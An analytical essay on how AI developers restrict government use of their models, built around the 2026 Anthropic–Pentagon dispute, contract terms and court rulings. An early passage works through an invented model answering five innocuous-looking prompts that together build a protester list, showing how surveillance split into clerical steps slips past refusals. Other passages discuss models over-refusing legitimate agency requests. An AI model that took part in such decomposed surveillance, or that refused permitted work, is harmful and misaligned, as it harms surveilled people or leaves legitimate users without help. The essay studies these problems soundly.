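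Any office might need the first task done. A transport company would use the second to check its vans, and a health agency would use it to look for people exposed to a gas leak. Tax offices routinely match duplicate records. The prompts give the place and the hour only as numbers, so none contains the word "demonstration". Heron answers all five correctly, which gives the ministry its list of protesters, with their names, addresses and opinions.

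Anthropic worried about this kind of use. In its account of the company's refusal to lower its guardrails for the Pentagon, Tom's Hardware explained that the data are scattered and often superficial, but AI can help assemble them into a cohesive profile. The harm comes from assembling the data, and no single request in the example describes that step.

Heron would have a better chance if it worked as an agent, a model that carries out a whole task by itself, because somebody would have to state the goal or let it see all the steps. That person could still lie about the goal, or could truthfully say that someone set fire to a shop during the demonstration and a judge has authorised a search for witnesses. The five prompts would be the same either way. If Larkspur trained Heron to refuse them, Heron would obstruct the arson inquiry, the gas-leak response and a good deal of ordinary office work.

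Legality isn't an easy test either. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Amodei argued in an email to the Pentagon that AI makes possible forms of surveillance "that existing law was not written to address". Every step in the example might be lawful, including the purchase of the file. A model given all the facts would then need some ground other than the law to refuse, and a government asking for "any lawful use" objects to refusals of that kind.

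The developer also has to know exactly what it forbids before it can train a model to refuse it. Anthropic's general policy forbade "domestic surveillance", and the company turned down contractors working with federal law enforcement on that basis. The Decoder's *Anthropic restricts surveillance use of Claude models, fueling tensions in Washington* pointed out that the wording left room for interpretation. People can argue about a vague phrase in a contract when a case comes up, but training needs many examples of both forbidden and permitted uses. If the raters disagree about which are forbidden, the model will learn to refuse inconsistently.

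Anthropic also told the department that Claude might collect more information about Americans than the user intended. Refusals wouldn't prevent this, because the request would be acceptable and the model would make the mistake while carrying it out.

### Developers loosen refusals for governments

Developers decide what their models refuse, and they have reasons to decide differently for a government. Caution about a description of an ambush is reasonable in a commercial model, because the user could be anyone, but an intelligence analyst needs a model that will work with such material.

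Claude did fail in this way. According to PJ Media, a conservative commentary site, the record before the D.C. Circuit describes the model refusing some government requests that involved threat assessments, classified documents and intercepted material describing violence. This account is second-hand and gives no count of the refusals, so they may have been frequent or rare. They are the kind one would expect, though, because the text concerned violence or secrets even when the task was only to read it.

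Anthropic offered national-security customers a different model, Claude Gov, and advertised in *Claude Gov Models for U.S. National Security Customers* (2025) that it would "refuse less" when working with classified information. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) noted with pride that Anthropic had been the first frontier company to provide custom models for national-security customers. The written rules also became looser. Judge Lin found that by January 2026, the usage policy for the Pentagon's platform partners permitted analysis of foreign intelligence, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection.

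The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), whose prompts the commercial Claude refused in 2025, had no such tailored model. A public-health agency has to ask about dangerous pathogens, a subject on which developers train commercial models to be especially cautious. The court's order doesn't specify which prompts Claude refused. The government's lawyers repeatedly cited the incident in their briefs as a reason to distrust Anthropic. Judge Lin saw no sign in the record that the CDC thought the limits malicious or even negligent, or that it was unhappy with the solution.

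Still, an email in the record from the contract talks, which ran from December 2025 to March 2026, describes the CDC issue as "almost resolved". Any remaining delay could matter to an agency in the middle of an outbreak. The incident supports the government's complaint that refusals get in the way of legitimate work. But it is poor evidence that the developer intended to obstruct that work, because the developer removed the refusals when asked.

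Outsiders can't tell what Claude Gov still refuses. They can't rely on the constitution, because Anthropic states in it that it wrote the document for its general-access models and that some models trained for specialised uses don't fully fit it. Some passages would bear directly on the dispute if they applied to Claude Gov. Anthropic wants Claude to refuse to help anyone seize or keep power illegitimately, even if Anthropic asks, much as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters. Anthropic has not published an equivalent for Claude Gov. Judge Lin's order adds only that "some" of the three layers of protection on commercial Claude also exist on Claude Gov.

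A large enough customer can ask the developer to train fewer refusals into the model instead of trying to break them itself. Anthropic agreed to most of what the Pentagon wanted but refused two uses.

### A safeguard or a defect?

The case for refusals is strongest where the developer has no other means of control. Refusals need no logs, network connection or cleared staff, and they work on the first forbidden prompt rather than after a journalist has uncovered the misuse. Removing them takes a deliberate decision and skilled people, and the licensee would have to explain the removal if asked. This is a real obstacle for an official acting alone, even if it is a small one for the institution.

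The D.C. Circuit's majority took refusal training seriously as a constraint on the model, but counted it against Anthropic. It wrote that Anthropic, by its own admission, "encodes restrictions into Claude", as quoted in Associated Press' *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Because Anthropic openly trains Claude to refuse certain tasks, Judge Gregory Katsas called the company's manipulation of the model's function a "certainty" rather than a risk, according to RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026).

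This seems to overrate what training can do about surveillance. Anthropic can train Claude to decline an explicit request to help monitor every American, but not to recognise the plan once someone has split it into clerical tasks, at least not without making Claude refuse ordinary clerical tasks too. Judge Lin's finding that Anthropic couldn't enforce its usage policy technologically is closer to the truth for the surveillance restriction, whatever one thinks of the law.

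The government's practical worry is reliability. The Straits Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of AI startup Anthropic* quotes Katsas on the prospect of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing important military operations to fail. "Shutting down" misdescribes a refusal. The model declines one request but remains available for the next, and an analyst can rephrase her question or read the document herself. The phrase fits better when a model is working as an agent on a long task and other systems need its result, because a refusal at step 40 can spoil the work done in the previous 39 steps.

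Officials might come to see refusals as a defect even if they work well, because most of them could be mistakes. Suppose a ministry sends 100,000 requests a month, and 100 of them belong to a forbidden programme. If the model correctly refuses 90% of those and wrongly refuses 1% of the rest, it produces 90 justified refusals and 999 mistaken ones. More than nine refusals in ten would then obstruct legitimate work. This assumes that the model can recognise the forbidden requests. For surveillance split into small steps, the 90% would be far lower, but the mistaken refusals would remain.

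Testing can address part of the worry, because a static model's refusals can be found before anyone depends on it. The Pentagon and the cloud providers could test each new version on the requests that analysts make most often, and reject any version that refuses too many of them. Judge Lin noted that the government's record contained no discussion of why such testing would fail to reveal hidden biases, and that the government had conceded Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

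No test covers everything, because a small change in wording can turn an answer into a refusal. Each new version also has to be tested again. The D.C. Circuit's majority reasoned that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour afresh every time it trains a new model, and that the department can't keep using systems that "remain trapped in amber", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). That is a fair point about depending on a supplier, but it applies to any developer whose next model might be worse at something the customer needs.

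A restriction that the customer doesn't know about would be more troubling. Lawfare reported that the government justified its actions partly by citing concern about undisclosed guardrails in Anthropic's products. A model that quietly gave vaguer answers on certain subjects would be worse for a commander than one that plainly declined, because he might act on those answers. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, who dissented, saw nothing in the law against a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions". An open refusal is also easier to deal with from an engineering standpoint, because the user learns at once that the model hasn't done the task and can find another way to do it.

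Refusals therefore seem worth having for obviously dangerous requests that few legitimate users make, such as help with a nerve agent. A government has little reason to resent these refusals, except at the few laboratories that need an exemption. For mass surveillance, refusals mainly stop careless users, and they annoy analysts whose legitimate work looks similar. A developer that cares about restricting mass surveillance needs some way to see how the requests fit together, or an enforceable contract.

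## What do contracts with governments let the developer forbid?

In an AI strategy memorandum of 9 January 2026, Pete Hegseth, the US Secretary of War, ordered the Pentagon to put standard "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services within 180 days, by 8 July (Department of War, 2026). He wrote that the department must use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications".

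A usage policy lets a developer forbid uses that the law allows. Under an "any lawful use" clause, the customer promises only to obey the law, which it already had to do. At most, the clause gives the developer a contractual reason to object to an illegal use.

The department had not yet released the wording of its standard clause when LexBlog described the policy in early 2026. The terms individual companies accepted are therefore better evidence of what a developer can still forbid.

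### The terms, company by company

Anthropic's two prohibitions, on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, applied whether or not the use was legal. The department accepted them for some time, and while they were in force it gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance and an agreement worth up to $200 million, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. In autumn 2025 the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform, and the department asked for a clause letting it, its contractors and its subcontractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept these two.

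Hegseth told Anthropic that other suppliers "would never hold any veto power" over the department. A prohibition written in advance differs somewhat from a veto, because the customer knows about it before signing and the developer doesn't rule on each operation. But the difference shrinks when the wording is vague and someone has to ask the developer what it covers.

OpenAI has published part of its contract, and the ban on directing autonomous weapons is narrower there than in the company's summary. The summary rules out any such use of OpenAI's technology. The contract permits "all lawful purposes" and forbids the department to let the system "independently direct autonomous weapons" only where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. It treats other high-stakes decisions the same way.

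The surveillance clause changed within days. The first version prohibited "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, as consistent with existing legal authorities. On 2 March 2026 OpenAI announced added wording that the system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance of U.S. persons and nationals". The parties agreed that this covers deliberate tracking with personal data bought from commercial sources. This is a gain for OpenAI because an agency may be able to legally buy data that it would need a warrant to collect. The department also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency (NSA), would not use OpenAI's services without a new agreement.

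Google's terms are known only through press reports. The Information reported in April 2026 that the Pentagon may use Google's models for "any lawful government purpose". According to Engadget's *Google and the Pentagon sign classified deal* (2026), the two sides agreed that the models "shouldn't be used for" mass surveillance inside the United States or autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight and control". Google reportedly has no right "to control or veto" the government's decisions. The Next Web's *Google signs classified AI deal with the Pentagon* (2026) cautions that the "lawful government purpose" wording rests on one anonymous source, and describes the deal as having no exceptions for surveillance or weapons. Both accounts could be true if the contract contains the "shouldn't" sentence but doesn't make it binding. Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and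 the Pentagon strike deal* reports that a source also confirmed an "all lawful use" agreement.

Less is public about xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, than about the other developers. It agreed in February 2026 to supply its model Grok for classified systems. The Next Web wrote that it signed "without apparent restrictions", which may only mean that nobody had reported any. In September, *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) reported on some records that came out after The Intercept sued for documents on the Pentagon's dealings with xAI, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.

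On 1 May 2026 the Pentagon announced a larger group of agreements for classified networks. The Department of War's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* lists eight companies, but not Anthropic. They are Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, NVIDIA, OpenAI, Oracle, Reflection and SpaceX, which now includes xAI. News reports differ on the number because the first press release listed seven and the department added Oracle a few hours later, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026). Some of the eight were still finalising their contracts when the agreements were announced.

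The department described the permitted use only as "lawful operational use", and Oracle (2026) said its own agreement was "for lawful use". Elizabeth Warren (2026), a US senator, complained in July that the department had given Congress no other details of the contracts. She asked whether all eight companies had the same terms, whether OpenAI's had changed since February, and whether the department had offered any of them narrower language that it had refused to give Anthropic.

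| Company | Permitted purposes | Surveillance of Americans | Autonomous weapons | Safety filters | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, before the dispute | Those its usage policy allowed | Mass surveillance forbidden | Lethal autonomous warfare forbidden | A monitor that Anthropic can't read and that can't block | Court findings |
| OpenAI | All lawful purposes | Intentional domestic surveillance forbidden | Forbidden where law or policy requires human control | OpenAI claims full discretion | Excerpts and a summary from OpenAI |
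| Google | Any lawful government purpose | "Shouldn't" happen, at least without oversight | "Shouldn't" happen without oversight | Google adjusts them on request | Mostly one anonymous source |
| xAI | Lawful operational use, under the May agreement | No restriction reported | No restriction reported | Not public | Press release and news reports |
| The other five | Lawful operational use | Not public | Not public | Not public | Press release |

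### Who decides what is lawful?

None of these terms, as published or reported, names anyone to settle a disagreement about the law. In practice, the department's own lawyers would decide whether a use is legal before it takes place. A court might decide later, but someone affected would first have to learn what happened on a classified network and then show that they have a right to sue.

The law also permits more than the phrase "any lawful use" suggests. Warren points out that no law prohibits the Pentagon from using lethal autonomous weapons in war. The main constraint is a department policy, Directive 3000.09, which requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A commander might meet that standard by approving a mission in the morning and leaving the weapon to choose its targets in the afternoon. OpenAI's clause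 applies where policy "requires human control", so it may forbid less than most people would assume.

A change in the law has different effects under different clauses. Suppose Larkspur, the invented developer, has licensed Heron to the interior ministry, and parliament passes an emergency law allowing the police to identify everyone at a banned march. If the licence permits any lawful use, the ministry can use Heron for this as soon as the law takes effect. If the licence forbids identifying people at demonstrations, the ministry still can't do so with Heron without breaking the contract. A third kind of clause would hold the ministry to the law as it stood when the parties signed.

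OpenAI says it has this third kind. It says its contract refers to surveillance and weapons rules "as they exist today", so later changes wouldn't loosen the limits. The published wording supports this only in part. It dates Directive 3000.09 to 25 January 2023, but in a sentence about testing weapons before deployment. The sentence on human control has no date and can easily be read as meaning whatever law and policy require at the time of use. The years in the names of the surveillance statutes, such as 1947 and 1978, show when Congress passed them and don't exclude later amendments. An unpublished clause may fix the rules in the way OpenAI describes.

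The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June, ordered the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days and review it every year. If OpenAI is right about its contract, the old version still binds the Pentagon when it uses OpenAI's models. If the undated sentence governs, the Pentagon can change what it has promised OpenAI by changing its own policy.

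The word "intentionally" in the amended surveillance clause leaves another gap. Suppose analysts buy the location records of ten million phones, most of them belonging to Americans, to look for one foreign agent. The analysts could say they were tracking only the agent, even though the model had processed everyone else's movements. Warren asked the department whether its contracts allow such incidental, non-targeted surveillance. The clause also begins with "consistent with applicable laws", so a government lawyer could argue that it doesn't prohibit surveillance that the law allows.

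Google's reported wording is weaker still because it uses "should not", which usually expresses an expectation, rather than "shall not", which creates a duty in a contract. The federal government's procurement regulation has defined "should" as an expected course of action to be followed unless it is inappropriate in the circumstances. If a court read Google's contract this way, the government could depart from the expectation by explaining why the case was special. It's also unclear whether "without appropriate human oversight" applies only to autonomous weapons or also to surveillance. If it applies to both, mass surveillance would be acceptable with appropriate human oversight.

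Google has no right to veto anything, so it can use the sentence mainly to object or to remind officials of what they said they intended. Axios reported that Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, called the sentence "aspirational language with no legal restrictions". If the reports are accurate, his description seems about right.

### Who sets the filters?

The right to set a model's filters can give a developer more control than a prohibition, because a filter can stop a request without anyone having to prove a breach. OpenAI says it keeps "full discretion" over the classifiers and other safeguards it runs for the Pentagon. Google reportedly agreed to adjust its safety settings when the government asks. Google's spokesperson said the company provides access through an API, partly on its own infrastructure. Google might therefore be technically able to block a use that its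 contract obliges it to allow.

OpenAI's claim comes from its summary of the agreement. The contract language it quoted covers how the department may use the system, but not who controls the safeguards. *Pentagon wanted an OpenAI system with fewer refusals* (Udinmwen, September 2026) reported on papers in which the Pentagon asked for a system that would rarely refuse a military request. The meaning of that wording is disputed. The Pentagon could ask for fewer refusals even if OpenAI has the final say, but this is the sort of request OpenAI would have to turn down. OpenAI had written in its post that it was unwilling to remove key technical safeguards to improve performance on national-security work.

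The June presidential memorandum makes "full discretion" harder to keep. The White House told national-security agencies to ensure, through contract clauses or other means, that no company has "the capability to prevent use of, disable or degrade, or materially modify" an AI system their people depend on, "without Federal Government knowledge and approval". The rule covers what a company is able to do, even if it would never do it, so a classifier that blocks prompts counts as a capability to prevent use.

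OpenAI's control over its classifiers depends on whether the approval wording applies to all three capabilities or only to modification. If it applies to all three, OpenAI can keep its classifiers as long as the government knows about them and agrees, which gives OpenAI much less than full discretion. If it applies only to modification, the government would have to remove any blocking classifier that OpenAI controls. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* interprets the memorandum as giving the government control of deployed systems but leaving much of the question of lawful use for later.

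Agencies must, as far as the law permits, end contracts with companies, including subcontractors, that repeatedly act against this policy. They may grant exceptions for up to a year at a time, for instance where an operation depends on the company.

The General Services Administration (GSA), which handles purchasing for much of the US government, proposed a different rule in March 2026. The draft clause in GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) gave the government a licence for "any lawful Government purpose" and barred the system from refusing a request because of the supplier's "discretionary policies". Suppliers did not have to retrain the model or alter its weights to comply. A developer would apparently have had to switch off a classifier that enforced its usage policy, but could have left the same refusal in the weights, where mistakes are slowest to correct.

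In June, GSA published a revision that pulled back from the sweeping licence, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). It issued the final clause on 28 September, to take effect on 19 October. Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026) explains that the clause applies only if the government is specifically buying a system in which a language model is a "material feature" and government data go directly into the model or come out of it. GSA's retreat didn't change the Pentagon's separate "any lawful use" policy.

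### Holding the government to its promise

OpenAI wrote that it could end the agreement if the government broke the terms, "as with any contract". But government contracts differ from most others in the supplier's right to end them over a breach.

Trope, in *When Deft Hands Are Needed*, uses Project Maven to explain the difference. In this Pentagon programme, Google's software identified objects in drone footage. More than 3,000 Google employees asked the company to cancel the work, but Trope thinks Google probably had no right to cancel. Defence contracts under the ordinary federal rules must include a disputes clause. It obliges the supplier to "proceed diligently" with the work until the dispute is over and to comply with the decisions of the contracting officer, who manages the contract for the government. A supplier that stops work, even because it believes the government broke the contract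 first, would probably be in serious breach itself.

OpenAI may have negotiated an express right to end the contract. The Pentagon also buys some technology through "other transaction" agreements, which are exempt from most of the ordinary procurement rules. If neither exception applies, OpenAI might have to keep supplying the model while it argues that the Pentagon is misusing it.

A legal dispute over a breach would be slow. A supplier normally takes its claim to the contracting officer first, and can then appeal to a board or sue in the Court of Federal Claims. These bodies mostly award money, and a supplier can't usually get an order that makes the government perform the contract. The developer would also have to show what it had lost. If a department used a model to monitor a million Americans and paid every invoice on time, the harm would fall on those Americans, and the developer might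 struggle to prove any financial loss. The parties could agree in advance on a fixed payment for each breach, but OpenAI's published contract excerpts include no such term.

They don't mention a right to audit the department's use either, or a deadline for the department to answer a complaint. The government has been careful to ask for such rights for itself:

- In October 2026 the Pentagon issued model contract language on "unbiased AI" under which a supplier has 15 business days to respond to a written notice about a suspect output, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Sets Contract Requirements for Procuring ‘Unbiased’ AI*. If the supplier doesn't make the required correction, the department has contractual grounds to act.
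- Under the March GSA draft, the government could run its own automated tests on the model at any time and suspend use until the supplier fixed a problem. A supplier that lost its contract for violating the draft's neutrality rules would also have paid reasonable costs of removing the model. The June version capped those costs and required written notice and a chance to put things right before the government could end a contract for cause.

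The March draft would also have restricted what a developer could see on its own servers. It required "eyes off" handling, which kept the supplier's staff from reading government data unless strictly necessary to provide the service or respond to an incident. It counted logs and metadata as government data. GSA left them out of its definition of outputs in the final clause, which may give a developer more room to study patterns of use, though prompts remain government data. Being able to study these patterns could matter as much as the wording of a prohibition to a developer worried about mass surveillance, because surveillance is easier to recognise in weeks of traffic than in one request.

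Refusing to sign again is a more dependable remedy than suing. Google finished its work on Maven, didn't seek the follow-on contracts, and still won other defence and intelligence work. If it had stopped halfway, that would have gone into the performance record that federal buyers consult when choosing a supplier. Refusal has more force when the customer can't easily replace the model. *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem* (Toh and Mullins, 2026) said in October that it was still unclear whether the Pentagon had found an adequate replacement for Claude, although the newer deals appear to give the Pentagon more control over how it uses the models.

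### When a contractor stands in between

Anthropic's usage policy reached the Pentagon through its platform partners, which had agreed to it. Anthropic could therefore enforce the policy most directly against those partners. US law generally doesn't let a subcontractor bring a contract claim against the government in its own name, so the subcontractor has to persuade the main contractor to bring the claim for it. If Pentagon analysts used Claude for something the policy forbade, a partner such as Palantir would have to choose between defending Anthropic's terms and keeping the Pentagon happy as a customer.

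Anthropic could still act against the partner, for instance by refusing to supply the next model. But the partner may not have chosen the forbidden use or been able to stop it.

The GSA drafts show how a government can override a developer's terms without negotiating with the developer. The March version of the clause would have prevailed over any conflicting commercial terms, including those of a model supplier that had signed nothing with GSA, and would have made the contractor responsible for the supplier's compliance. Baker Botts' *GSA’s New AI Clause* gives the example of a 200-person company that sells a document-analysis tool to the Department of Veterans Affairs. The company would have had to certify that its AI provider met every requirement, even though its only agreement with that provider was a set of click-through terms it couldn't negotiate.

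Under GSA's final AI contracting clause, contractors must pass certain duties on to subcontractors that handle government data, and contractors remain responsible for models they don't control, according to The Legal 500's *GSA's New AI Contracting Clause* (2026). A small contractor will probably ask its model provider for better terms. A large developer can refuse and lose one customer, but if every contractor asks for the same terms, refusing means giving up much of the federal market.

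### May a government fine-tune or distil the model?

When the US government buys commercial software, procurement rules have traditionally given it only the rights in the licence the seller normally offers the public, provided that licence is consistent with federal law and meets the agency's needs. The government usually gets broader rights in software whose development it paid for. Buying access to a commercial model therefore doesn't, by itself, give an agency the right to copy the weights, retrain them or build a substitute.

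The Pentagon has good reasons to want more rights to AI systems. In the early 2000s, government auditors found that it had trouble planning the maintenance of aircraft such as the C-17 and F-22 because it hadn't acquired enough rights to their technical data. It doesn't want to depend on one supplier for AI in the same way. According to Trope, the rights it usually buys let it operate and maintain a system but don't usually let it upgrade the system. In August 2025 the department published a guide to help its contracting officers negotiate the rights they need for AI systems. Depending on the negotiations, those rights could let the department change a system without the original developer's involvement.

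The public contract terms don't establish what the developers of the leading models can forbid. The public excerpts from OpenAI's contract don't mention fine-tuning, distillation or copying. The full details of Google's agreement are classified. The two prohibitions in Anthropic's policy cover what people do with Claude, not models made from it.

The March GSA draft was more explicit about fine-tuning. The government would have owned any version of a model fine-tuned specifically for it, while the developer kept the base model. This split is awkward because a fine-tuned model is mostly the base model with some of the numbers changed. When the contract ended, the developer would have had to delete the tuned version from its systems and the government's licence would have expired, so an agency could have ended up owning a model it had no licence to run. Mondaq reports that GSA added protections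 for contractors' existing intellectual property in the final clause.

The March draft didn't address distillation. It gave the government ownership of everything the model produced for it and barred the supplier from training on that material, but it set no matching limit on the government. An agency could have argued that training a student model on its own documents was a "lawful Government purpose". The supplier could have replied that a licence to operate a system and receive its outputs doesn't permit the agency to replace it. A court would have had to decide which reading was better.

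The White House's June memorandum told agencies to help companies protect their models against "malicious distillation attacks", but also to adapt commercial AI, share customised versions across the national-security agencies where possible, and set up joint exchanges of data and models. A model that one office has tuned or distilled could reach others quickly. If OpenAI's exclusion of the NSA covers only services OpenAI itself provides, it might not cover a student model that another part of the Pentagon trained on OpenAI's outputs.

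An "any lawful use" clause could weaken a developer's power to forbid distillation. A commercial licence may forbid customers to train competing models on the model's outputs, and under the traditional rule that ban would bind an agency too. But such training isn't generally a crime, so an agency could claim that the clause permits it despite the ban. A developer that wants to keep a government from distilling its model should therefore have the contract prohibit distillation separately and state that the "any lawful use" clause doesn't override the prohibition.

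## What can a government do when a developer refuses its terms?

A private customer that dislikes a developer's terms can bargain or buy elsewhere. The US government did both with Anthropic in early 2026. It also barred its contractors from using Claude in Pentagon work and threatened to compel Anthropic to supply the model. A few months later, in a separate matter, it made the company switch off two products.

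### From ultimatum to exclusion

Anthropic and the Pentagon had been exchanging draft terms since December 2025. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California described their emails as respectful, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier if it wanted one. But Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Challenge to Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Label* (2026) says the department was also unhappy about an Anthropic executive's question to a contractor, which press reports in the court record link to the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January.

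First-hand accounts of the dispute are scarce, as CDR Salamander complained in *Understand Anthropic vs. Department of War* (2026). The best account of the decisive meeting, on 24 February, comes from Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of policy, who attended it. She isn't a neutral witness, but the government did not dispute her description.

According to Heck, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable. He said nothing about the models being unsafe or open to tampering. He then said that if Anthropic did not accept "all lawful uses" by 5 p.m. on 27 February, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and stop it from working with the department, the department's partners or any other agency. Alternatively, he might use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic provide its services without the restrictions.

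The Defense Production Act, passed in 1950, lets the president make private companies put national-defence orders ahead of their other work. The Act probably wouldn't have given Hegseth what he wanted. Under the Commerce Department's rules for such orders, a supplier may normally reject one if the buyer won't meet its regularly established terms of sale, and Anthropic could have argued that its usage policy was one of those terms. The government could have replied that the rules let Commerce order a supplier to accept anyway. No court had to decide the question, because Hegseth's department chose to exclude Anthropic instead.

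An order under the Act might have removed Anthropic's limits on the copy of Claude Gov that the Pentagon already had. Those limits were purely contractual, so cancelling them would have required no technical work. Forcing Anthropic to train a new model with fewer refusals would have been much harder. The government would have depended on skilled people working against their will, and it would have struggled to tell whether they had done their best.

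Judge Lin later counted the two threats against the government, because the Act would have treated Anthropic as essential to national security while the designation treated it as a danger. The threats aren't strictly inconsistent, since a customer can depend heavily on a supplier it distrusts, but a department that really feared sabotage by Anthropic would be unlikely to want to force the company to build the department's next model.

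Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. In a statement reproduced in thezvi's *Anthropic and the DoW*, he said Anthropic could not "in good conscience" agree. He accepted that military decisions belong to the department, not private companies, and said Anthropic had never objected to particular operations.

At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, but gave agencies such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced that he was directing the designation and that no company doing business with the US military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. Taken literally, this meant that a military supplier couldn't use Claude even for office work such as writing invoices.

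Michael set out the department's reasons in a four-page memo on 2 March, and Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two separate statutes on 3 March. On 4 March, the day Anthropic received the notice, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft and wrote, "I think we are very close here." Judge Lin found the email hard to reconcile with his memo, which described Anthropic as an unacceptable threat.

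Exclusion threatened far more of Anthropic's income than losing the Pentagon as a customer would have. Its Pentagon agreement was worth at most $200 million over two years, but Anthropic told the court that the full set of measures could cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". An injunction limited the damage before anyone could check that estimate. Still, one partner with a multi-million-dollar contract had already replaced Claude in its work for the Food and Drug Administration, and more than a hundred business customers had asked Anthropic what the measures meant for them.

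The government kept using Anthropic's products where it wanted them. In April, after the company announced its Mythos model, news outlets reported that the National Security Agency and NASA were starting to use it, and Amodei talked with White House officials about further collaboration. Judge Lin noted that the government offered no evidence to explain why it would work with a company it considered an intolerable risk.

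### Why two courts reached different results

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because only the D.C. Circuit may review designations under one of the two statutes. Judge Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California blocked the government's measures on 26 March in the *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction*, but on 8 April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the designation before it. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* recounts that the D.C. Circuit weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage how the military obtains AI during a war.

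The statute in Judge Lin's case, section 3252 of title 10 of the US Code, dates from 2010, when Congress worried that a global market in information technology exposed the Pentagon to attack. It covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage a national-security system, "maliciously introduce unwanted function" or otherwise subvert it. The Pentagon's 2012 instructions gave foreign intelligence services and terrorists as examples of adversaries. On 27 August Judge Lin held that Anthropic did not fit the statute's definition. According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, she ruled that the statute doesn't cover a company that enforces contractual limits in good faith.

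She also found that the government had skipped steps the law requires. Before excluding a supplier, the secretary must determine in writing that less intrusive measures aren't reasonably available, and the record didn't show which ones the department had considered. Hegseth's ban on all commercial activity went further than section 3252 allows, since that statute covers only certain sensitive systems.

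In finding retaliation, she treated Anthropic's public statements about its two limits as protected speech, even though they concerned a contract under negotiation. The government did not dispute that its measures would deter an ordinary company from speaking. She concluded that Anthropic's speech was a substantial motive because Hegseth had attacked the company's "arrogance" and "sanctimonious rhetoric", and Michael had written that the risk grew as the company became more hostile in the press. The government then had to prove that it would have taken the same measures if Anthropic had refused quietly.

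Judge Lin decided that it had not. The two limits had been in force for two years, during which the department had given Anthropic a security clearance and praised Claude. The government also said in a court filing that it would have feared secret changes to the model whatever its contractual rights, so signing alone wouldn't have spared Anthropic the measures. That statement is weaker evidence of retaliation than the officials' words, because a company can lose a customer's trust by how it negotiates as well as by what it tells the press.

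The D.C. Circuit ruled two to one on 25 September under section 4713 of title 41, part of a 2018 law on federal supply chains. That section defines supply chain risk more broadly than the older statute does. The risk may come from "any person", not just an adversary, and the list of acts ends with "otherwise manipulate" instead of "otherwise subvert". Judge Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held that Anthropic manipulates Claude when it trains the model to refuse tasks. The majority accepted that the company had "noble intentions" but held that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". It had "no quarrel" with Judge Lin's conclusions under the older statute.

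Judge Henderson, dissenting, argued that "manipulate" takes its meaning from the words around it, such as "sabotage", and so covers only deceptive and subversive acts. The text gives some support to a broader reading, because "maliciously" applies to only one item in the list, and a company can "extract data", another item, without malice. But "otherwise manipulate" supports Henderson's reading, because it suggests that the acts before it are kinds of manipulation, and most of those are things an enemy would do.

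Henderson's argument about consequences seems stronger than the majority's answer to it. She warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to "agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat". Every major developer trains its models to refuse some requests, so on the majority's reading they all manipulate their products. OpenAI, which says it has full discretion over the classifiers it runs for the Pentagon, would risk the same designation if it used them to block something the department wanted. A developer that wrote a limit only into the contract would face less risk than one that also built it into the product.

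The 2018 law allows exclusion only if the secretary finds that it is necessary and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. But the majority let Hegseth make "a clean break" without examining every possible use of Claude by every main contractor. If a secretary can meet the requirement by saying that alternatives are too much trouble to examine, it won't restrain him much.

The courts also disagreed about why the Pentagon acted. The D.C. Circuit held that the department excluded Anthropic for rejecting "a contract term that the Department deemed essential", not for supporting AI regulation. This is partly compatible with Judge Lin's findings, because she was judging the president's order and Hegseth's ban on all commercial activity as well as a designation, and the speech at issue was mainly Anthropic's criticism of the department during the dispute. The president's post could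 have been a punishment even if the formal exclusion was an ordinary procurement decision. But Michael's memo was the main justification in both cases, so the judges disagreed about what it showed.

Judge Lin also held that the government should have given Anthropic a hearing before acting. The D.C. Circuit disagreed, holding that urgency allowed one afterwards. It held that Anthropic had received one, because the department sent its supporting materials on 19 March, Anthropic responded, and Hegseth refused to reconsider on 3 June.

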